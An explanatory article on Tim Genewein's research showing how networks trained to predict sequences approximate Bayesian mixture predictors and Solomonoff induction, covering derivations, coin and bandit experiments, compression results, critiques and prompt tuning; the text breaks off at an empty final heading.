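# Tim Genewein's research on agents and sequence models as Bayesian predictors

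## Why would training a network to predict make it a Bayesian reasoner?

Tim Genewein, a researcher at Google DeepMind, studies what neural networks learn when they are trained only to predict. Since 2019, he and various co-authors have argued that a network trained to predict each next symbol in sequences from many different sources will come to behave like a Bayesian reasoner. It will act as if it held a range of hypotheses about where the sequence comes from, weighted each by how well it fits the evidence so far, and predicted accordingly. This behavior follows from the training objective without anyone programming it in, under two conditions that real networks only partly meet.

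Genewein took a degree in telematics in Graz and in 2012 began a doctorate in a Max Planck research group on sensorimotor learning. His page there distinguishes adapting to the present task from extracting what a whole family of tasks has in common, and the later papers apply that distinction to neural networks. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) supplied the theory, and *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested it on small networks. Genewein is a co-author of both, and of *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023). He is one of three joint first authors of *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang et al., 2023) and one of four equal first authors of *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein et al., 2024). He is the sole lead author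 of the two most recent papers, *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss et al., 2025) and a review, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya et al., 2026).

### The training loop

In these papers, a task is one source of sequences, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A coin that lands heads 20% of the time is a different task. The task distribution gives the probability that the training process draws each task. It serves as the prior, which in Bayesian statistics is the set of probabilities a reasoner gives to the hypotheses before seeing any data. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, the probabilities after seeing the data, by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the data, then rescaling so that the results add up to one.

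The network's score is its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each symbol that came next, summed over the sequence. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. For a single symbol, the loss is one bit if the network gave the right symbol a probability of 1/2, two bits if it gave 1/4, and much more if it confidently predicted a different symbol.

Genewein and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, set out the training as a loop of four steps:

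1. Reset the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
2. Draw a task from the task distribution.
3. Generate a sequence from that task.
4. Take a gradient step, a small change to the weights that lowers the log loss on that sequence.

This is called memory-based meta-learning. The network receives no task label, so it can predict well only by inferring the task from the sequence. The weights stay fixed after training, so any adaptation must happen in the network's memory or, for a transformer, in how it processes the preceding text. This adaptation is called in-context learning.

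### The derivation

Write τ for a task, P(τ) for the probability of drawing it, and P(x | τ) for the probability that it generates the sequence x. Since the network does not see τ, its training data come, as far as it can tell, from a single blended source:

ξ(x) = Σ P(τ) · P(x | τ), summed over all tasks τ.

This ξ is the Bayesian mixture predictor. Now let π be any other predictor, such as a half-trained network. Averaging over sequences drawn from ξ, its expected log loss splits into two parts:

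E[−log π(x)] = E[−log ξ(x)] + KL(ξ ‖ π), where KL(ξ ‖ π) = E[log (ξ(x) / π(x))].

The identity follows from adding and subtracting log ξ(x). The first term is the mixture's own loss, which does not depend on the network's weights. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π and ξ give every sequence the same probability. Lowering the log loss therefore brings π closer to ξ, and only the mixture achieves the lowest possible loss.

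A reader might take ξ for a fixed average, as though the network learned to predict the typical coin and left it there. Ortega and colleagues warn against this reading. Dividing the probability of a sequence by the probability of its beginning gives the mixture's prediction for the next symbol:

ξ(next | past) = Σ P(τ | past) · P(next | τ, past).

The weights are now posterior probabilities, which change with every symbol. The same updating is visible in the training data. Among training sequences of coin tosses that begin heads, heads, tails, coins that favour heads are over-represented by exactly the amount given by Bayes' rule, because they produce that beginning more often. The share of these sequences that continue with heads is therefore the Bayesian prediction, and a network that matches the frequencies in its data will reproduce it without explicitly computing a posterior. Researchers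 call this amortised inference because the work of inference is done during training, and the finished network produces the answer in one pass.

The mixture's loss on each individual task is also bounded relative to that of a predictor given the task from the start. Since ξ(x) is at least P(τ) · P(x | τ), the mixture's loss on any sequence is higher by at most log 1/P(τ). With 1,024 equally likely tasks, the difference is at most ten bits, however long the sequence is.

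### Two conditions

In the 2023 paper, Genewein and colleagues name the conditions: realizability, which means that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the mixture predictor, and convergence, which means that training reaches that setting. Both are strong assumptions. Grau-Moya and colleagues call their own version unrealistic and remark that, once it is granted, the conclusion follows tautologically, which seems fair. The mathematics establishes that the mixture predictor is optimal, but experiments are needed to find out whether gradient descent reaches it.

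The 2023 paper proves one part of realizability, that a predictor without memory cannot in general approach the mixture. Such a predictor's forecast for step t ignores everything before t, but the posterior weights depend on the history. Extra capacity does not help, even if it lets the predictor represent each individual task perfectly.

Li and Teng, who are not among Genewein's co-authors, work out in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) what happens when the conditions hold only approximately. If a network's expected log loss is within η bits of the optimum, the shortfall adds at most about 0.69 η to the total squared error of its predictions, averaged over tasks in their training proportions. On a single rare task, however, the added error can grow as η divided by the task's probability. To put numbers on their construction, suppose a sequence of zeros and ones has an opening stretch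 with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the mixture. A predictor could agree with the mixture everywhere else but guess fifty-fifty for the hundred symbols after that opening. Its expected log loss would rise by at most 0.01 bits, too little to see on a training curve. Yet on a task that always begins that way, its predictions would be useless for those hundred symbols.

According to the 2025 paper, models will get closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve. A falling loss means that they get closer on average over the training distribution, but not necessarily on every task.

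### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose the training process draws each coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1. The mixture predictor's probability of heads is then (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2), a formula that goes back to Laplace. Suppose the coin lands heads, heads, tails, heads.

| Toss | Probability of heads beforehand | Outcome | Probability given to the outcome | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
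| 1 | 1/2 | heads | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2/3 | heads | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3/4 | tails | 1/4 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3/5 | heads | 3/5 | 0.74 |

The four probabilities multiply to 1/20, a log loss of 4.32 bits. For the fifth toss, the predictor gives heads a probability of 2/3, up from 1/2 before the first toss. It applies the same rule throughout, so the prediction changes only because the counts do.

Over four tosses this learning does not help, since a predictor that always gave heads a probability of 1/2 would have lost 4 bits. Over a hundred tosses with 75 heads, that predictor loses 100 bits and the mixture loses about 84.3. A predictor that used the correct bias of 3/4 from the start would lose about 81.1, so the mixture lost roughly three bits because it had to learn the bias.

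### What the memory has to hold

To apply Laplace's rule, a predictor needs only the number of heads and the number of tails, not the order of the tosses. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic because it contains all the information in the past tosses that helps predict future ones. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 different sequences but only eleven different pairs of counts.

Ortega and colleagues infer from this that a trained network's memory must work as a state machine, a device that moves from one internal state to another with each input, and that its states must carry the sufficient statistics. For the coin, the states form a triangular grid in which heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same point. They trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses, plotted its memory in two dimensions, and found a grid much like the predicted one. Later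 experiments, beginning with those of Mikulik and colleagues, made the comparison quantitative.

The training objective doesn't require the memory to be this compact, though. A network may keep several distinct states where one would do, and two training runs may produce different machines. The theory doesn't guarantee anything about the transitions on sequences longer than those in training. Some families of tasks also allow no such shortcuts, because every different past needs its own prediction, and the number of cases to learn then grows exponentially with sequence length.

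The argument holds even when nobody sets up the tasks. If a network with finitely many memory states reads one endless stream, it must return to some state again and again. Cutting the stream at each return gives pieces that amount to separate sequences, all beginning from the same memory state but each with its own hidden starting condition in the source. A network that keeps learning on such a stream is meta-learning, whether or not anyone intended it. Ortega and colleagues point out the drawback that nobody then controls what it meta-learns. Genewein and colleagues similarly describe today's large language models in the 2025 paper as implicitly meta-trained on a rich task distribution that nobody knows.

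### From predictors to agents

Ortega and colleagues extend the scheme to agents, which choose actions as well as receive observations. They give three templates, all built on the same loop of drawing a hidden task and rolling out a sequence. The first is the predictor described so far.

Their second template produces a Thompson sampler, an agent that in effect draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as an expert would if that hypothesis were true. Training requires an expert policy for every task. The agent acts and receives an observation, and the loss measures how far its action probabilities are from those of the expert, who knows the task. This is still prediction under log loss, but the agent predicts expert actions instead of observations. Because the agent picks its own actions without knowing the task, those actions are not evidence about which task it is in. They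 count as interventions, and only the observations update the posterior.

The third template uses rewards instead of an expert. The network learns to estimate, for each action, the total reward to expect from then on. It acts almost at random at first, and training gradually makes it favour the actions with the highest estimates. If training succeeds, the agent is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other agent that starts without knowing the task gets more reward on average over the task distribution. It explores only when doing so increases the total reward it can expect. With two slot machines of unknown odds and one pull left, the Bayes-optimal agent takes the machine that looks better, since there is no later pull in which to use new information. A Thompson sampler may still try the other one.

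The drawback of this third template is a weaker link between theory and training. A predictor is trained to match a fixed set of data, but here the data depend on the agent's own behaviour, and the best behaviour is unknown until training finds it.

### When the tasks are all computable sources

Everything so far depends on the task distribution. How broad could that distribution be? Ortega and colleagues ask what number comes after 1, 2, 3, 4 and propose 29, which a fourth-degree polynomial can produce. Almost everyone prefers 5 because its rule is simpler.

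Ray Solomonoff turned that preference into a prior in the 1960s. If a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, is given coin flips as its program, the chance of hitting on a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^−ℓ, so every extra bit halves a program's weight. Solomonoff induction is the Bayesian mixture predictor over all computable sources under this weighting. It is a universal predictor, meaning it learns to predict well on every computable source, given enough data. The guarantee for single tasks carries over, and Delétang and colleagues show that the predictor's loss exceeds that of any rival program by at most the length of that program in bits.

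No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and some run forever. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore cap program length, running time and output length, and prove that the capped distribution approaches Solomonoff's as the caps rise. A network trained on the outputs of randomly drawn programs approaches Solomonoff induction in the limit, under the same two conditions as before.

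Training such a network on log loss also trains it to compress data. A technique called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a lossless compressor whose output is at most about two bits longer than the predictor's log loss on the file, so a lower log loss means a smaller compressed file.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a language model's low loss, which means it compresses well, is compatible with Solomonoff-like induction but does not establish it, because a model can exploit statistical regularities without weighting programs by their length. This argument is sound, and the derivation supports it. Training pulls a network towards the mixture over the sources that produced its data. For a network trained on random programs, that mixture approximates Solomonoff's, but for one trained on human text it is a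 mixture over the sources of human text, and nobody has shown that this is the same as Solomonoff's mixture.

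## How close do trained networks come to the Bayesian ideal?

Researchers can measure how far a network falls short of the Bayesian mixture predictor only when the data source is simple enough for them to compute the mixture. Genewein and his co-authors have run three such studies, one on coins and slot machines, one on sources that change without warning, and one on the output of random programs. In the third, they could only approximate the mixture. Nobody can compute it for large language models, so the case for reading them as Bayesian predictors relies on extrapolation and indirect evidence from compression.

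### Coins and slot machines

Mikulik and colleagues chose fourteen families of tasks with known solutions. In ten, the network predicts the next observation, such as a coin toss, a draw from three categories, or a number from a distribution with an unknown parameter. The optimal predictor follows a simple updating rule like Laplace's. The other four are bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of two slot machines to collect as much reward as it can. The best strategy there uses Gittins indices, which score each machine by its likely payoff plus the value of learning more about it. The researchers used LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and episodes of 20 steps.

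The researchers gave each network and the matching optimal predictor the same observations and added up the divergence between their predictions over the episode. For the bandits they compared rewards instead, since several strategies can be equally good. The trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from their optimal counterparts. Training runs that started from different random weights behaved differently early on, then converged on the same optimal behaviour.

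Matching behaviour does not show that the network gets its answers in the same way. Mikulik and colleagues therefore borrowed a test from theoretical computer science. One machine simulates another if every state of the second translates into a state of the first, so that the translated states follow one another correctly and produce the same outputs. They ran an approximate version in both directions:

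1. Feed both machines the same inputs and record their internal states. The network's state has 64 or 512 numbers, the Bayesian predictor's only two to four.
2. Reduce the network's state to as many dimensions as the Bayesian one, keeping the directions in which it varies most.
3. Train a small separate network to translate one machine's states into the other's.
4. On 500 new episodes, measure how far the translated states are from the real ones, and how much the output differs when the receiving machine works from a translated state.

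Translating the network's states into Bayesian states produced almost negligible errors in both states and outputs. The reverse translation sometimes gave the wrong outputs. Genewein and his coauthors suspect that the network keeps distinctions it does not need, such as the order of the tosses. If it has two states for the same counts, no translation can map the Bayesian predictor's single state to both.

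In the direction that worked, the error in the translated states was often no lower for trained networks than for untrained ones. Even a recurrent network with random weights maps almost every input history to a different point in its memory, and a flexible translator can recover the counts from that. Finding the counts inside a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training put them there, and the matching outputs add little to the behavioural comparison. The reverse direction is a stricter test because the network must produce the right output from the counts alone. Its partial failure is hard to interpret, though, because the procedure sets the rest of the network's memory to average values, which could itself disturb the output.

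### Sources that change without warning

In the 2023 study, Genewein and colleagues used training sequences of 256 zeros and ones, divided into segments. A coin with a fixed bias produces each segment, and nothing marks the switch to a different coin. A run of five ones could mean that the coin has changed, or it could be luck, so the predictor has to weigh both possibilities at every step.

If the switches were visible, a predictor could simply reset its counts at each one. After n symbols of the current segment, of which k were ones, it would assign probability (k + ½)/(n + 1) to the next symbol being a one. The researchers call this predictor the KT Oracle and use it as an upper limit on performance.

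Two other algorithms, Partition Tree Weighting (PTW) and LIN, work without the oracle's information. PTW assumes that the sequence has a ½ probability of switching at its midpoint. If it does, each half has a ½ probability of switching at its own midpoint, and so on, which gives an average of four switches in 256 symbols. LIN accounts for every possible division into segments and assumes that a switch becomes less likely the longer the current segment has lasted. Each algorithm is Bayes-optimal for data that fit its assumptions, so the team generated such data and compared networks with the matching algorithm on 10,000 new sequences.

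On the LIN data, every training run of every architecture matched the algorithm almost exactly. On the PTW data, the best runs of the LSTMs, the Transformers and the recurrent networks with an added memory stack were close to optimal, and the plain recurrent network was slightly worse. When switches came at fixed intervals, all the architectures learned when to expect them and performed as well as the KT Oracle. In the 2026 review, Genewein and colleagues put the gap to PTW at around 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) for a whole sequence.

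The team had no exact algorithm to compare with when segment lengths were drawn uniformly at random, but networks trained on such data predicted it better than LIN did. This suggests that the method could be used to train good predictors where nobody has derived one.

The team tested the PTW-trained networks on segments of random length, which differed from their training data. These networks did slightly better than PTW itself, but the more closely a network had matched PTW, the less robust it was. LIN-trained networks did about as well as LIN. The networks had learned the assumptions built into their training data, and those assumptions also determined where they did badly.

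All the networks also got worse, relative to PTW, on sequences longer than those in training, though the LSTMs declined least. In one example, an LSTM was given 512 symbols with no switch, and its predictions were worst around symbols 128 and 384. Symbol 128 is the most likely switching point in the training data, and the network seems to have extended the pattern to 384, a multiple of 128.

### Data from random programs

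Grau-Moya and colleagues worked towards covering all computable sources. They began with variable-order Markov sources, in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of the last few symbols. Context Tree Weighting is an exact Bayesian algorithm for these sources. The largest Transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close.

For the general case, they designed BrainPhoque, a small programming language with seven instructions. They drew programs at random, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks on the outputs, which were at most 256 symbols long. Most random programs print nothing of interest. Favouring combinations of instructions that were more likely to print something interesting made interesting programs 137 times as common. They prove that changing the sampling probabilities in this way keeps the mixture universal under mild conditions, chiefly that no program's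 probability falls to zero.

Nobody can compute Solomonoff induction for these sequences, so the team used an upper bound on its loss. They took the program behind each sequence, removed redundant instructions, and calculated the negative logarithm of its probability. Solomonoff induction's loss should be no higher than this, since its mixture includes that program along with all the others that give the same output. Every network beat the bound without access to the programs. However, the bound is loose, so a network can beat it and still be far from Solomonoff induction.

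The team trained five architectures in three sizes, and larger networks generally had lower losses on every kind of data. Longer programs produced sequences that were harder to predict.

The researchers then tested the program-trained networks on other kinds of data. Transformers transferred best to a set of fifteen algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string, and LSTMs to the Markov sources. The gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks was small, and the baseline on the Markov sources was a predictor that guesses at random, though the paper describes the transfer as remarkable. Networks therefore learn something reusable from random programs, but this is far from predicting well on every computable source.

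The networks also did worse on Markov sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. The LSTMs' predictions gradually got worse and the Transformers failed badly, while Context Tree Weighting works at any length. In the 2026 review, Genewein and colleagues think the Transformers probably failed because of how they encode positions, since the later positions never came up in training. They conclude that a network's behaviour outside the training distribution depends on its architecture, and that Bayesian theory gives no guarantee there.

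### From small networks to language models

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues used the link between prediction and compression to test language models indirectly. They used models trained on text, with frozen weights, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. A model that had learned only the statistics of text should compress images and speech poorly. The table shows some of the results reported in the 2026 review, with compressed size as a percentage of the original.

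| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Images, counting the model's own size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 68.6 |
| PNG (for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 61.7 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 60.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 216.5 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 262.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,048.0 |

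The small Transformer more than doubled the size of images and speech, while the largest version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, compressed both better than the formats designed for them. The comparison somewhat favors the language models, because every compressor was limited to chunks of 2,048 bytes, the most that fit in the models' context, and standard programs do better on longer files. A more serious drawback, shown in the last column, is that Chinchilla's weights take up about 140 gigabytes and are needed to unpack the file.

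In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), including Genewein, looked for models small enough to beat standard compressors even when the model's own size is counted. They trained on 165 gigabytes of raw bytes from text, images, audio or combinations of these. According to the 2026 review, models with up to 20 million parameters met this goal on a gigabyte of data. But Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues found that the models generally transferred weakly to kinds of data absent from training. A model trained on text and images could compress images from a new collection well, but not audio. The ability to transfer must therefore appear between 20 million and a billion parameters, or depend on the mix of training data, and nobody has yet established which.

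The 2026 review by Genewein and colleagues draws on these results to argue that large pretrained models are best understood as amortised Bayesian predictors that approximate Solomonoff induction, and that calling them statistical matchers understates what they do. Its other main example is a Transformer trained to reproduce a strong chess engine's evaluations of positions from ten million games. The network plays well without searching ahead, though not as well as the engine. It plays well even in positions that were not in its training data, so memorisation cannot explain its play.

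The review describes several limits to the claim. The gap to Solomonoff induction is large and will never close completely, a Transformer with a fixed context cannot run every algorithm, and human text does not cover the output of all programs. The review also leaves open why large models do well on new tasks. The training data may be so broad that few tasks are really new to the model, or the success may come from the architecture, in which case the Bayesian argument would not explain it. These explanations are hard to separate because nobody has a good definition of a "task" in internet text.

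### What a small average gap can hide

The review divides a network's loss on a source into the source's own randomness, the extra loss the ideal predictor incurs because it doesn't know the source, and the gap between the network and the ideal predictor. It expresses this gap as an average over the whole mixture of sources. That works for the average training loss, but for a single source the gap must be averaged over that source's own sequences, and the result can be far larger.

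Li and Teng's bounds show how much larger the error can be on a rare task. If a network's expected loss is η = 0.01 bits above the optimum, the added squared error is of order 0.01 on average, ignoring constants. On a task with a prior weight of w = one in a million, it can be of order η/w, or 10,000. The ideal predictor's error on that task would stay below 14.

These errors are totals over a whole sequence, so an error of 10,000 takes thousands of symbols to accumulate. Shorter sequences limit the size of the error but also make it easier to miss. The gap of 0.014 bits reported for the 2023 study is compatible with a network that guesses fifty-fifty throughout one sequence in about 18,000. A test set of 10,000 sequences would more likely than not contain no such sequence. There is no sign that the networks in that study failed in this way, but such a small average gap does not rule it out.

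Li and Teng prove that their bound is tight, in the sense that predictors with errors this large exist for infinitely many computable sources, but they do not show that gradient descent finds such predictors. When tasks form a family, the average error over the family depends on the family's total weight, so a rare task is safer if there are many related tasks. Their results also suggest that a developer can limit the error on a neglected family by reserving a share λ of the training data for it. The added error there is then at most of order η/λ, plus a term that grows only with the logarithm of 1/λ, however rare the family was before.

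Approximation is more harmful in Solomonoff induction. The ideal predictor's error grows in proportion to the length of the shortest program for the source, but with an approximate predictor, every extra bit of program length can double the added error. The choice of programming language also starts to matter. In the ideal theory, switching languages adds a constant c to the program length, the overhead of translating between the two. For an approximate predictor, the bound on the average error multiplies η by 4 to the power c, which is about a million for an overhead of ten bits.

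### Are language models approximating Solomonoff induction?

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* objects that low loss does not establish Solomonoff induction, and also questions where a preference for simple explanations would come from. Log loss rewards a model for matching whatever data it receives. Developers change that target when they filter the data, repeat some of it or add synthetic examples, and the loss does not determine those choices. More computing power brings the model closer to the same target but does not add a preference for shorter programs.

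The mathematics here is right, and the review answers part of the objection well. When the training data come from random programs, as in the work of Grau-Moya and colleagues, the data already favor shorter programs, so the loss needs no special term. The critics accept that this can happen but would attribute the preference to the data generator. The main disagreement is about human text. The review suggests that a large and varied collection of text and code can serve as a biased but approximately universal distribution. However, the review's universality theorem requires every program to have nonzero probability, and nobody has shown that human writing comes close to meeting that condition.

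The critics also consider compression a weak test, since repetition and local patterns can be enough for a good score. In one of their experiments, Context Tree Weighting coded the next bit substantially better than a Transformer but was no better at extrapolating or at recovering the generating mechanism. They propose comparing sequences that are equally compressible by statistical means but come from programs of different complexity. In the review's favour, Chinchilla's results on images and speech and the chess network both show that training can produce abilities well beyond memorised text. But nobody tested whether either model favours shorter programs, so these results don't answer the objection.

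The critics also gave 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, streams of digits from a class of 177,591 programs. They compared the models' losses with those of a simple counting code of the kind the KT Oracle uses. A Bayesian mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 can never trail it by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 symbols, even the best model trailed the code by 4.5 bits, the median model by 36.5 bits, and the worst by 128 bits. On streams of 256 symbols, three models levelled off at a deficit of 7 to 13 bits, but others kept falling further behind.

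This is evidence against the idea that such models are good general-purpose predictors of simple digit streams. It is weaker evidence against the Bayesian reading, because the critics chose the weight of 0.10. A mixture over the sources of human text might give a digit-counting rule far less weight, and a weight between 1 in 128 and 1 in 8,192 would account for a final gap of 7 to 13 bits. The models that kept falling further behind are harder to explain this way, because a true mixture that includes the code at all must eventually stop losing bits to it. To fit them into the review's account, one would have to assume that real networks only approximate the mixture, and that long streams of program-generated digits may lie outside their training data. That is plausible, but then the theory makes no firm prediction for these models on this test.

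## What does the Bayesian view explain about in-context learning and prompting?

A prompt is the text a model is given to continue. For a Bayesian mixture predictor, it is evidence that shifts the posterior towards the tasks likely to produce such text. In the 2025 paper, Genewein and colleagues use this to work out which tasks a prompt can and cannot prepare a model for. Their answers hold for an ideal predictor and fit small networks trained on coin flips fairly well, but the evidence from large language models is mixed.

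### What a prompt can do

In the 2025 paper, a prompt is optimal if it makes the pretrained predictor as good on the target as a predictor designed for it. Such a prompt exists whenever the target is a single task that had some probability in pretraining, because enough well-chosen evidence will concentrate the posterior on that task.

Prompting a Bayesian predictor to match a particular task can take a lot of evidence. Suppose pretraining covered coins of every bias equally, so the ideal predictor follows Laplace's rule, and the target coin lands heads 1/5 of the time. Six tails bring the predicted probability of heads to 1/8, and five tails with one head bring it to 1/4, so no six-flip prompt gives exactly 1/5. Three tails do, but they leave the bias so uncertain that a single head afterwards moves the prediction to 1/3. The best six-flip prompt has one head. Over the next 50 flips, it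 reduces the expected excess loss, compared with a predictor that knows the coin's bias, from about 2.1 bits without a prompt to about 0.8.

Now suppose someone picks a coin of bias 0.2 or 0.8 at random and keeps flipping it. Pretraining covered both coins, but no prompt made of real flips can make the predictor ideal for this target. Updating a uniform prior on flips can only produce a posterior with a single peak, and the target has two, at 0.2 and 0.8. After ten heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 11/12, while the ideal predictor for this target never goes above 0.8.

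The difference in loss grows with the length of the sequence. The ideal two-coin predictor loses at most one bit more than a predictor that knows the coin, however long the sequence is, because each coin had a prior probability of 1/2. The uniform-prior predictor loses about 2.1 bits more than a predictor that knows the coin over 50 flips and 3.1 bits more over 200, and this excess grows by about one bit each time the length quadruples.

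A prompt may also fail when the target task is substantially new, meaning that it calls for behavior unlike any task in pretraining. A coin bias that never came up in pretraining does not count as substantially new, since pretraining covered nearby biases. Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what would count for a large language model. They cite Petrov and colleagues, who found that tuned prefixes can bring out skills a model already has but may not teach it new ones.

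In principle, a universal predictor avoids these limits. For any computable target, including the two-coin mixture, there is a prompt that will make Solomonoff induction imitate it. But the prompt Genewein and colleagues construct is a series of ever longer samples from the target, and it has to grow with the length of the sequence to be predicted. Nobody knows whether a short prompt could do the same.

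### Adapting networks trained on coins

To test this, the team trained an LSTM and a one-layer Transformer on 100-flip sequences from coins with uniformly random biases. They then adapted each network to one of the two targets using 50-flip sequences, and tested it on 200-flip sequences.

They tried all 64 prefixes of six real flips. They also tuned soft prompts, each made of six vectors of 128 numbers, fed in where the network would normally use its internal code for a flip. Gradient descent sets these numbers, which need not match the code for heads or tails. For comparison, they tuned the network's weights, either all of them or through LoRA, which keeps the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to them.

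On the single coin, soft prompts made both networks optimal, and they lost little accuracy even at 200 flips. No other prefix reached the optimum, not even the best of the 64 real ones. Most weight-tuning methods also did very well.

On the two-coin mixture, no kind of prefix reached the optimum. Soft prompts improved on the unadapted network, but lengthening them from 6 vectors to 25 barely helped. Tuning all the weights reached the optimum, as did LoRA on the Transformer. These results fit the theory, although it strictly covers only prefixes made of real coin flips, and no proof rules out a soft prompt that would succeed.

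The team also tuned soft prompts for networks with random weights. These networks have no pretraining distribution, so a prompt cannot serve as evidence. Even so, six soft vectors made an untrained Transformer predict nearly as well as the ideal predictor, both on the two-coin mixture and on coins of random bias, where the network has to approximate Laplace's rule. The effect faded quickly beyond 50 flips and was almost absent in the LSTM.

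Soft prompts must therefore work at least partly by changing the network's activations directly, so their success on the single coin is weak evidence for the Bayesian account. Their failure on the mixture is better evidence, because without the theory there would be little reason to expect a prompt to work for one coin but not for a mixture of two.

Genewein and colleagues expect soft prompts to beat ordinary text prompts in large models too, given enough data to tune them. But their experiments may exaggerate the advantage, because each soft vector had 128 numbers while a real coin flip had only two. In large models, the vocabulary is usually bigger than the internal vectors. Tuning the weights instead permanently changes how the model behaves on everything else, unless someone keeps a copy of the old weights.

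### Good prompts can look wrong

In *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (2025), Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, including Genewein, looked for the best prompts by trying every possible one up to a given length. In one case, pretraining used only two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.7, and the target was the 0.7 coin. The best prompt was all heads, rather than the roughly 70% heads one might expect.

This is because each head favors the 0.7 coin by 3.5 to 1, while each tail counts against it. Seven heads and three tails, a typical sample from the target, give odds of about 340 to 1, whereas five heads in a row give 525 to 1 and ten give about 276,000 to 1. The best prompt is the one that best separates the target from the other tasks in pretraining, so understanding it requires knowing what those tasks were. When pretraining covered all biases evenly, the best prompts did resemble the target, if both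 the prompt and the sequence to predict were long enough.

Searching for the best prompt using a limited sample of the target task was also unreliable. In some set-ups, a larger sample made the search less likely to find the best prompt, because many prompts scored almost equally well. Choosing a near-optimal prompt barely reduces performance, but it makes any explanation of why the prompt works doubtful.

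The team found a similar effect with expert demonstrations. They trained predictors on the play of slot-machine agents ranging in skill from random play to full Thompson sampling. Each prompt showed eight plays by an agent, and the predictor then continued for 300 plays on new machines. Predictors earned less when prompted with expert demonstrations than with the best prompts, or even with a handwritten prompt that showed no exploration. This is probably because an expert explores a good deal in its first eight plays, which looks much like random play and so gives little evidence of skill.

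This matters because developers often give models expert demonstrations to imitate. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that Genewein co-wrote, tests language models on such imitation with long demonstrations. Genewein and colleagues suggest that condensing these demonstrations into a tuned soft prompt may work better.

Wenliang and colleagues also tried prompts that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to make GPT-2 and Gemma-3 better at predicting positive or negative film reviews. The sentiment of the best prompt did not always match that of the reviews. The search rarely found the best prompt with 250 reviews, and found it half the time with about 1,700. These results resemble the coin results, but they don't confirm the explanation because the ideal predictor for film reviews is unknown.

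### Tasks that were not in training

In 2021, Xie and colleagues gave an influential Bayesian account of in-context learning in language models. They considered an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are sources whose output depends on an unseen state that changes over time. They showed that this predictor learns from examples in its prompt by implicit Bayesian inference, as long as the sources are regular enough and easy enough to tell apart. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, their theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

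Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) seriously challenged the Bayesian view in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*. They trained Transformers on a fixed list of regression tasks, in which the network has to infer a hidden rule from examples. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks closely matched the Bayesian predictor for that list and could not solve new tasks. Networks trained on far more tasks could solve new ones, but only by departing from that predictor. In one series of runs with small networks, the change came at about 2,900 tasks.

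This poses a problem for the argument from log loss. An ideal predictor for a finite list of tasks gives no probability to any task outside the list, so a perfectly trained network should fail on new tasks. Genewein's coin experiments could not reveal the problem, because each training sequence used a newly drawn coin bias.

The best reply comes from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They compare two Bayesian predictors, a memorising one whose prior covers only the tasks on the list and a generalising one whose prior covers the whole distribution that the list came from. They model a trained Transformer as a weighted average of the two, with weights that shift during training:

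log odds of memorising = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training data, and K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, measured by the compressed size of their code and data. The team fitted α, β and γ to the network's predictions. Early in training the complexity term outweighs the loss term, and the network generalises. Later the loss term can overtake it, and the network starts to memorise. A longer list makes the memorising predictor more complex, which delays the switch.

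With only three fitted numbers, the formula predicted the networks' outputs well across three kinds of task, including under training conditions left out of the fit. In linear regression it explained 97% of the variance on average. It also led the team to dispute a claim by Raventós and colleagues. The team found that networks keep drifting slowly towards memorising even with a long list.

Wurgaft and colleagues cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, assuming that networks are biased toward simple solutions and learn somewhat inefficiently from data. This is reasonable, but it means the argument no longer rests only on the training objective, because log loss alone favors the memorising predictor. The ability to solve new tasks comes from the simplicity bias, which they assume based on other work and do not derive from that objective.

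### Tests on language models

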